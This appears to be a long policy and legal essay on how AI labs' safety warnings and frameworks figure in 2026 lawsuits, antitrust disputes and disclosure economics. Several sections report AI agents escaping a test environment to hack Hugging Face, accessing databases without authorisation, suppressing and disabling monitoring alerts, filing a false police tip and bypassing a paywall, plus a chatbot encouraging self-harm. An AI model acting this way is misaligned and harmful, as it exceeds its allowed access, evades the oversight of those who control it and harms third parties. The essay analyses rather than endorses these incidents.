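Deceptive-marketing law may also discourage labs from making specific commitments. In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a group that evaluates labs, graded five of them on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its own developer. OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps. Meta showed no evidence of a plan. Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* attributes some of this silence to legal caution. It cites a lawyer who told TechCrunch that an overly specific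 promise becomes a deceptive-marketing claim if the company fails to keep it.

Investors sued General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise over statements by Cruise executives that its cars were "fully driverless" and "Level 4", a term from an engineering standard. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan held that the investors could not sue over "fully driverless", which meant only that nobody sat at the wheel. It let them sue over "Level 4" because that term had a technical definition the court could compare with what the cars did. For this reason, Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise AI companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements.

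This is good advice for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but everyone else loses if companies follow it. "High", as OpenAI defines it, is useful to security staff and regulators because they can check it, which is also why "Level 4" was useful to the investors' lawyers.

### What a binding framework prevents

The case for making frameworks binding is that labs could easily drop voluntary promises. Before SB 53, a lab could delete an inconvenient safeguard the week before a launch and say nothing. Now a large developer has to follow its published framework or publish a new version and explain the change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, since developers can choose their own plan and change it when necessary, as long as they don't violate it or lie about it.

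The act also limits how vague a lab can be. A large developer has to describe in its framework how it defines its thresholds and what it does when a model crosses them, so a framework that stated only good intentions would probably be illegal. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a compliant framework.

Forbidding revisions altogether would be a mistake, because some are improvements. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised parts of the 2025 version, especially on security, but called the old version's approach to misuse "deeply confused" and said the new version had fixed it.

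OpenAI seems able to tolerate binding frameworks. It opposed SB 53 in 2025, according to Scott, but now wants the law strengthened to require monitoring of models during training. In June 2026 it proposed a federal law that would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

The weakest point of the Californian system is that the lab rates its own model and so decides which of its promises apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which independent assessors check what companies publish. SB 53 requires a lab to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar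 on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor who can see the test results could question a rating that is too low, which nobody outside the lab can easily do now.

An audit would be less effective against a lab that openly weakens its framework. SB 53 requires the lab to publish a justification for each material change. The attorney general can act if the justification is missing or misleading, but the change stands if the justification is honest, even if it is weak.

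## Lawsuits that quote the labs' warnings

Only California's attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53. Many more people can sue under older laws against unfair business practices, negligence and collusion. By late 2026, nonprofits, subscribers, bereaved families and ten states had sued AI labs. Their lawyers often quoted the labs' statements but disagreed about whether the labs had told the truth.

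| Filed in 2026 | Who sued whom | Main accusation | What the plaintiffs use the labs' statements to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive marketing of a dangerous product | OpenAI knew of the dangers but told customers the product was safe |
| September 18 | Subscribers v. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI | An illegal agreement to slow down | The companies' leaders made the agreement in public |
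| October 14 | Eight states v. OpenAI | Deceiving consumers | OpenAI's assurances of safety were false |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | Unfair business practices | The labs' warnings are true |
| November 16 | California v. OpenAI | Deception and public nuisance | OpenAI understood the danger and gave false assurances about it |

### Nonprofits that take the labs at their word

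The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI have asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop all five defendants from developing more advanced models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts halt unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A public nuisance is a harm to the community at large, such as a polluted river.

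In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits suing the labs agree with their warnings about danger: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Plaintiffs usually accuse companies of lying about their products, but these plaintiffs argue that the labs believe their technology could kill everyone, know they can't reliably control it, and keep building it anyway, so a court has to stop them.

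The nonprofits support the first step with quotations dating back to 2014, several of which are weaker evidence than they look. For example, they cite Amodei's 25% estimate and add that, according to Amodei, "this threat" includes a large-scale biological attack. Their source for the attack is a news report from July 2023, two years before he gave the estimate. Combining the two statements makes the claim sound more specific than either one.

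Two of their quotations from Altman date from 2015. In a February blog post he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The same year he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI was founded that December and Altman isn't a defendant in this case, so the company can argue that these earlier remarks are not its own statements.

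The nonprofits take the prediction that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and the phrase "permanently destroy humanity" from a Google DeepMind paper, but they cite a Fortune article about the paper rather than the paper itself. The researchers used the phrase as an example of severe harm, and most of their 145-page document is about how to prevent such harm.

Meta faces the same demand as Anthropic, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the nonprofits much less to quote. He mentioned "safety concerns" about misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and the need to keep control of superintelligence.

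The most recent quotation is probably the most useful to the nonprofits. On November 10, two days before they sued, Anthropic amended the registration statement for its planned public offering. The nonprofits quote the amended statement's warning about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident", which Anthropic said might be more than the entire insurance industry could underwrite.

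Anthropic wrote this for investors, who would bear any losses that insurers didn't cover and could sue if the company had left the risk out. The nonprofits use it to warn the public, which is reasonable up to a point, since victims may go uncompensated if the company that harmed them lacks the insurance or money to pay them. The statement also helps the nonprofits argue for an injunction, which courts generally grant only if paying damages afterwards would be an inadequate remedy, because Anthropic has suggested that the damages could be too large to insure. But the statement concerns the size of the loss (L in Learned Hand's formula) and doesn't estimate its probability (P).

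### The agent incidents as evidence

The nonprofits open their complaint with incidents that have already happened, because the labs could answer that all these fears are speculative. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's Claude sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

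These incidents vary enormously in seriousness, and some, such as getting around a paywall, are far less serious than the destruction of civilisation. The nonprofits need an argument to connect such incidents to that outcome, and the labs' warnings provide one, because the labs themselves have said that more capable models will be more dangerous and harder to control. The incidents also make those warnings look less like guesswork.

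The labs disclosed some of this evidence themselves. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Anthropic revealed a series of incidents with government websites, including the one in Philadelphia, where Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. All five incidents in the complaint's opening paragraph involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A court couldn't tell from this list whether the other defendants had fewer incidents, or detected or disclosed fewer.

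### What stands in the nonprofits' way

The labs had not answered the complaint in court when the first reports appeared. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately respond. The labs are in an awkward position. Anthropic, for example, can hardly tell a judge that catastrophic risk is not real after telling lawmakers and investors that it is.

Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits may meet this requirement, because California's highest court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet it by showing that it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission.

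The remedy the nonprofits seek is a bigger problem. California judges can decline to hear a case under this law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy that belongs with lawmakers or regulators. Ordering five companies to stop frontier development would settle such policy on a huge scale, and the legislature has already chosen, in SB 53, to regulate this work rather than forbid it. The suit therefore seems more likely to fail because of the remedy than because a judge doubts the warnings.

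### Eight states that say OpenAI overstated safety

A month earlier, eight states had sued OpenAI on nearly the opposite theory. In a coordinated effort described in Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and they are using a consumer-protection strategy that had already won $942 million from Meta.

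The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time talking to it. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about the product's safety and did not adequately disclose risks it knew about. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans."

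Neely interprets the suits as being about what OpenAI said rather than whether its model is dangerous. This fits the deception claim, which the states could use OpenAI's assurances to prove. But besides penalties and changes to ChatGPT, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. Such an order would make sense only if self-improving models are dangerous. As evidence that they are, the states could cite OpenAI's own safety framework, which lists self-improvement among the abilities that could lead to severe harm.

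OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, but conceded that no system can be perfect. It also asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, not just one company. In court it may argue that general statements about caring for safety are too vague to deceive anyone, though that argument would be weaker against a specific assurance to parents.

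### Suits over deaths and injuries

The best-known suit over a death linked to ChatGPT is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the family of Adam Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. He died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with the chatbot. His family alleges that ChatGPT told him it would not try to talk him out of his feelings, helped him plan his death and offered to write a suicide note. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

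Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed. In May 2026, for example, the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman. The main evidence in cases like these is users' conversations with ChatGPT.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on many of the same deaths, and everything it quotes from the Raine family's complaint comes from the conversations. It adds evidence from OpenAI's own publications, including technical documents, to show what the company knew.

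The clearest example is from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI warned there that unsafe prompts could lead the model to produce harmful answers, including "advice on committing crimes". Florida's lawyers conclude that OpenAI has known for years that its product is "actually advising users" on how to commit dangerous acts. But OpenAI warned only that the model could give such advice, and the report describes GPT-4, whereas Raine and several of the others used a later model, GPT-4o. The report is still decent evidence that OpenAI could foresee this kind of harm.

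Florida uses the Preparedness Framework differently, to argue that OpenAI broke its own rules. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and cut months of testing to one week, although the framework called for experts and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively. It quotes an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." That could count as evidence of negligence, but the framework was mainly about large-scale disasters, and a few more weeks of tests on weapons and hacking might not have revealed that the chatbot was too eager to agree with a suicidal teenager.

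A later admission by OpenAI is much more relevant to these injuries. In April 2025 the company acknowledged that an update had skewed GPT-4o toward responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was explaining a mistake it had just corrected, and Florida uses the explanation as evidence that the product was defective.

Florida also quotes Altman's remarks about the end of the world. These have little to do with whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers, but they make him look callous, and he is a defendant. Florida's more damaging quotation is a reassurance he gave at a TED conference in April 2025, when he said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low". According to Florida, he said this on the day Adam Raine died.

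In September 2026 Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

### California's suit over the agents

On November 16 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the same Unfair Competition Law as the nonprofits, as well as the state's power to abate public nuisances. As a public official, he doesn't have to show that the attack cost him money. His requests would also be easier for a judge to grant: he wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the risky ones.

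Bonta's argument depends on the contrast between what OpenAI knew and what it promised. OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, he writes, so it knew what its models might do. It had also assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, assurances he calls misleading. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

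Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures from after the attack. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and it later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint includes both disclosures, as well as OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

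OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. It also cited its technical reports and the independent ones as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort". Bonta disputes the transparency, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He is therefore using OpenAI's disclosures as evidence that it was dangerous while also accusing it of hiding information.

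### Why accuracy is still safer

In these cases, the nonprofits use the labs' warnings against them, while the eight states use the labs' reassurances. The two kinds of statement have different roles, though a lab's lawyer might conclude that the company will be sued whatever it says.

The nonprofits are suing the labs for building the technology, and they cite the labs' warnings only as evidence. Without those warnings, the nonprofits could still have cited the Hugging Face attack and the outside experts who share their fears. They also sued Meta, whose leader had said far less about danger.

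In the states' suits, OpenAI's assurances are a large part of the alleged wrong. Without those assurances, the deception claim would rest mostly on OpenAI's alleged failure to disclose risks it knew about, and an adequate warning would be a good defense against that accusation. An accurate warning can therefore remove much of a deception case, while giving the nonprofits a little more evidence. Deception cases are also the greater threat at present, because state officials are bringing them and can seek penalties that the nonprofits cannot. Florida, for instance, can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

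Exaggerating the danger is also a mistake. It gives opponents a quotation that the lab can't easily take back, and it doesn't protect the lab from claims about a specific harm it never mentioned. Amodei's 25% estimate wouldn't be a defence against a parent's complaint that nobody warned them about a chatbot's effect on a teenager.

The first limit on accuracy as a protection is that a lab's statements can only be as accurate as its monitoring. OpenAI's staff may have sincerely believed that their test environments were secure, but the assurance was still wrong, and sincerity is generally no defence to a deception claim. The company would have been safer describing what it had checked than promising that the agents could not get out.

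A lab's warning must also reach the people who rely on its reassurances. Florida's complaint against OpenAI quotes a document the company published about ChatGPT's dangers, yet accuses it of making no effort to tell the public about them. These claims are compatible because few parents read technical reports, and the advertisements they did see allegedly left the dangers out.

Finally, an accurate statement can describe indefensible conduct. If a lab truthfully reports that it has lost control of its agents 80 times and then carries on as before, the 81st incident will look reckless. Nobody could accuse the lab of deception, but its candour would strengthen the negligence and nuisance cases against it. The lab would then have to change its conduct, because rewording the disclosure wouldn't help.

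### The antitrust suit

The accuracy of the labs' warnings helps them least in the subscribers' case, because the plaintiffs don't have to show that the labs said anything false. On September 12 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in the federal district court that covers San Francisco, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the main rivals in AI agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers will get less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that none of the companies immediately responded to a request for comment.

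The plaintiffs quote the leaders' statements to prove that an agreement exists, which is the hardest part of most such cases because companies normally collude in secret. But executives who publicly support an idea aren't necessarily promising to carry it out. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts that suggest an actual agreement, since rivals often behave alike without one. Four executives endorsing a slowdown on the same day suggests an agreement more strongly than most parallel conduct does, but they don't appear to have set a speed, a date or a way to check on one another.

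Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government should mediate such discussions or at least enable them with a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The plaintiffs could cite this to show that he knew the plan might be illegal, although it also shows him asking for permission. Altman's reply is more useful to them, because he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". In context, however, he might have meant safety measures at OpenAI rather than a joint slowdown.

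If the court finds an agreement, the labs can't defend it just by saying that the danger is real. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The labs would have to show that their cooperation helped competition or did not restrain it. Agreeing on a common safety test would be much easier to defend on those grounds than agreeing to release models later.

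The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the labs' fears. He said AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements. His clients don't object to the labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, requests the law protects as petitioning the government. But Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

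A lab can still slow down alone, since one company's independent decision is not an agreement. But after the events of September 12, it may be harder to prove that a decision was independent. When OpenAI announced its pause in training, it said the reason was that it needed better safeguards. The subscribers could try to present the same pause as OpenAI carrying out its part of an agreement.

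## How rivals and political opponents use the warnings

The lawyer for the subscribers in the antitrust case shares the labs' fears, but many of the labs' critics don't, and they cite the same warnings as proof that the labs frighten people for profit. Competitors also use claims about AI's dangers against each other, most openly in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where both sides had to explain away their own warnings.

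### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry influences regulation so much that the rules protect it instead of the public. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, traces the remarks to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

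Sacks's theory is that Anthropic scares legislators into passing rules that are expensive to follow, which it can afford to do but a startup can't. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) interpreted the core claim as being that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic, and called that a convenient argument for people who want AI to advance faster.

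Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei published a rebuttal siding with Vice President JD Vance's views on AI. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

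People in the industry had made similar accusations. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei replied that he had never said anything like that. In November, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude in a largely automated attack, Yann LeCun told a US senator on X that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him with "dubious studies". LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave many of its models away and stood to lose if new rules made that harder.

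The charge fits California's SB 53 badly, because the law's heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. Those include Anthropic, which endorsed the law, but almost no startups. The charge is more plausible for a licensing system like the one Amodei proposed in June 2026, in which the government could block any new frontier model that failed its tests. A newcomer would have to cover the cost of passing those tests before it had sold anything.

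The columnist Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, describes a financial motive for seeking regulation. He argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs to preserve the oligopoly it shares with a few rivals. Critics on the left also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Someone can therefore believe both that the danger is real and that the labs would like to profit from the response.

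If Anthropic has been trying to capture the federal government, it has had little success, as a Commerce Department order in June 2026 took its two newest products offline. A selfish motive also wouldn't make the warnings false, since the British and American governments saw in their own tests what Mythos could do.

Sacks has not always dismissed those warnings. In June 2026 he treated Fable's jailbreak as a serious danger when he defended the Commerce Department's order. In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He may believe that the hacking ability is real but the wider fears are unfounded, which would be consistent. But he took the danger seriously when doing so supported action against Anthropic, and played it down when Anthropic wanted something from the government.

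### When the rivals agreed

In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly attacked Sam Altman's house with a firebomb and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman asked the public to tone down the debate about AI, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed it.

By late July he had called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and had said on a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

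In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown and wrote that Anthropic had kept informing the public about risks "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". This time his competitors backed him. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, 2026). The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). The rest of the industry was divided, according to ABC News (*Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

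These endorsements weaken the claim that Anthropic invented the danger to beat its competitors, because those competitors had no reason to support a fiction aimed at them. But all four companies could gain from a slowdown if it also kept newcomers out. Sacks immediately made a similar argument, telling the labs to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If they feared superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply agree not to build it.

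Sacks called the warnings a scheme by Anthropic when it was issuing them largely alone, then a scheme by all the labs once the others joined in. Internal documents about why the labs issue warnings would be better evidence than how many labs issue them, but none that support the charge seem to have surfaced.

Sacks was right that a lab can slow down without a waiver, at least by itself. In November Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Sacks was on weaker ground when he told the labs to stop seeking an approval process because product liability already disciplines them, since US courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. (In the EU, strict product liability will cover standalone software from December 9.)

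### Musk's comparison of Grok and ChatGPT

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put about $38 million into it. In 2024 he sued Altman and the company for turning a charity into a business, a claim that could have been worth as much as $134 billion. He argued in part that a company seeking profit would neglect safety. By then he had founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

In September 2025 OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk under oath about an open letter he had signed in March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He denied signing it to help his own new company. He also claimed that xAI put more weight on safety: "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT."

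That comparison was poor evidence. Far more people use ChatGPT, so more deaths would follow conversations with it even if the two chatbots were equally safe. The cases against ChatGPT were also still allegations.

In January 2026, the month before the transcript became public, nonconsensual nude images made with Grok flooded Musk's social network, X. Some reportedly showed minors. By the time the transcript came out, California's attorney general and the EU were investigating, and other governments had blocked or banned the chatbot, according to PoweredByAI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying ‘nobody committed suicide because of Grok’* (2026).

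Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about xAI's business and Grok. She mostly refused in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), writing that Musk's "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". She barred only a side trial about xAI's corporate documents.

Musk testified in late April that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, but he later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. Over hours of questioning, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk, whose own company publishes such documents, replied, "Why would it be a card?" Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles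 on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) adds that Savitt confronted him about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses".

Savitt also suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material, but he had not raised the nude images by April 30. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) speculates that OpenAI was saving them for later or avoiding them because the law on chatbots' behaviour is unclear. OpenAI also faced lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT, so it had good reason not to invite jurors to compare chatbots. At that point, mainly reporters had used Grok's record against Musk.

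OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout the trial that Musk had sued to slow down a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Sacks had accused Anthropic of much the same thing.

### OpenAI's motion against Stuart Russell

Musk's only expert witness on AI was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied the subject for nearly fifty years. OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to exclude him, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist". Yet Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

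The Midas Project, which also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, pointed out the contradiction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. It also pointed out a second one: OpenAI's lawyers claimed that a race at the expense of safety was irrelevant to the case, but OpenAI's own charter warns of such a race. The group had its own grievance against OpenAI, which had subpoenaed its communications as part of the Musk dispute.

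OpenAI's position is partly defensible, because a company can think a risk is real and still object that hearing about it would frighten a jury in a case about something else. At a hearing on March 13, the judge indicated that she would probably let Russell testify, and OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least exclude testimony about the risk to human existence. According to Local News Matters, he said Russell had put that risk at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years without a scientific basis, and that jurors might start worrying about their families. Those rates compound to about 10 to 26 percent over ten years, and the top of that range is close to Amodei's 25 percent. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had only cited estimates by industry leaders. OpenAI was therefore trying to exclude the kind of number that heads of AI labs give in interviews.

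But "alarmist" is a judgement on the warning itself, and Altman had put his name to a very similar one.

On March 25 Gonzalez Rogers ruled on Russell's four opinions separately.

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling AI, it carries substantial risks | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks | Admitted |
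| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

She excluded the fourth for two reasons. First, an expert may not simply pass on other people's hearsay, and Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own. Second, to the extent his opinion relied on those unsupported numbers, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. If Musk had offered Altman's own warnings against OpenAI, hearsay would have been less of an obstacle because they would have been an opposing party's statements, but the objection about prejudice would have remained.

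The order also shows that it matters who issued a warning. The judge excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left. But she allowed two former board members to testify about an article on AI regulation because they had written it.

According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on April 30, telling the judge, "We all could die because of AI." She replied that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and that she suspected plenty of people did not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands. Russell testified the following week about cyberattacks, models that pursue the wrong goals, and a winner-take-all race. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* notes that none of this by itself showed that OpenAI had broken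 a specific founding promise.

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory but that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk announced an appeal and blamed a "calendar technicality". The verdict form shows that the jury did not rule on his allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

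The warnings did not decide the case, but OpenAI's motion may still cause the company trouble. The nonprofits that sued in November can quote the motion's word "alarmist" alongside the extinction statement and argue that OpenAI's view of the danger changes with its audience.

### Do danger claims sell?

Critics who call the warnings marketing assume that the warnings benefit the lab, which is plausible. A lab that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also calling it powerful. A staged release makes the product scarce, lets the lab choose its first customers, and gives those customers an advantage over everyone else. People who worry about AI may prefer to work for or buy from a company that seems to share their concern.

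The most direct evidence concerns staff and comes from Amodei. In his November essay, he says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party, gives no figures, and is describing good practices rather than warnings. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

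Customers wanted Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it, and federal agencies reportedly did too. But they would probably have wanted a model that finds serious flaws in their software even if Anthropic had never called it dangerous.

Investors were also keen. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, some brokers called its shares among the "hardest" to find, and by May it was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public at $1.3 trillion in November, two months after Amodei had called for a slowdown. Its rapidly growing revenue could explain those prices. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in April, although by the Financial Times' count it wrote about risk and regulation only about an eighth as often as Anthropic. At most, the figures suggest that frequent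 warnings don't scare investors away.

The evidence that claiming a model is dangerous increases demand for it is therefore thin. A much better test would compare demand for equally capable models whose makers warned about them to different degrees, but nobody seems to have done this.

If the benefit is real, it gives labs a reason not to understate what their models can do, and perhaps a reason to exaggerate. But it would apply only to some claims of danger, such as reports of a model's hacking skill. Reporting that its filters failed or that its agents switched off their monitoring does not help a lab sell its models.

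## Why penalties for candour can discourage testing and disclosure

A lab that publicly reports a danger in its model may face lawsuits or restrictions that a quieter lab avoids. This added burden, on top of dealing with the danger itself, is the lab's disclosure penalty. A large penalty gives the lab a reason to keep quiet about dangers, and can also give it a reason not to test for them. Economists worked out both effects for ordinary firms decades ago, though they started from a much more optimistic result.

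### Why silence should look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie about it. A seller with a full box will label it. Buyers can then infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 apples will label that box too, and so on down to the empty box. In the end, buyers correctly assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this unraveling. It happens even when the seller is a monopolist whom the buyers will never meet again.

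Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer does best to adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. The salesman then does best to disclose everything.

If labs were in the same position, they would hardly need a disclosure law. Everyone would know that a lab had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, and would assume the worst if it published no result. A lab with a mildly worrying result would therefore publish it, even if doing so brought a modest penalty.

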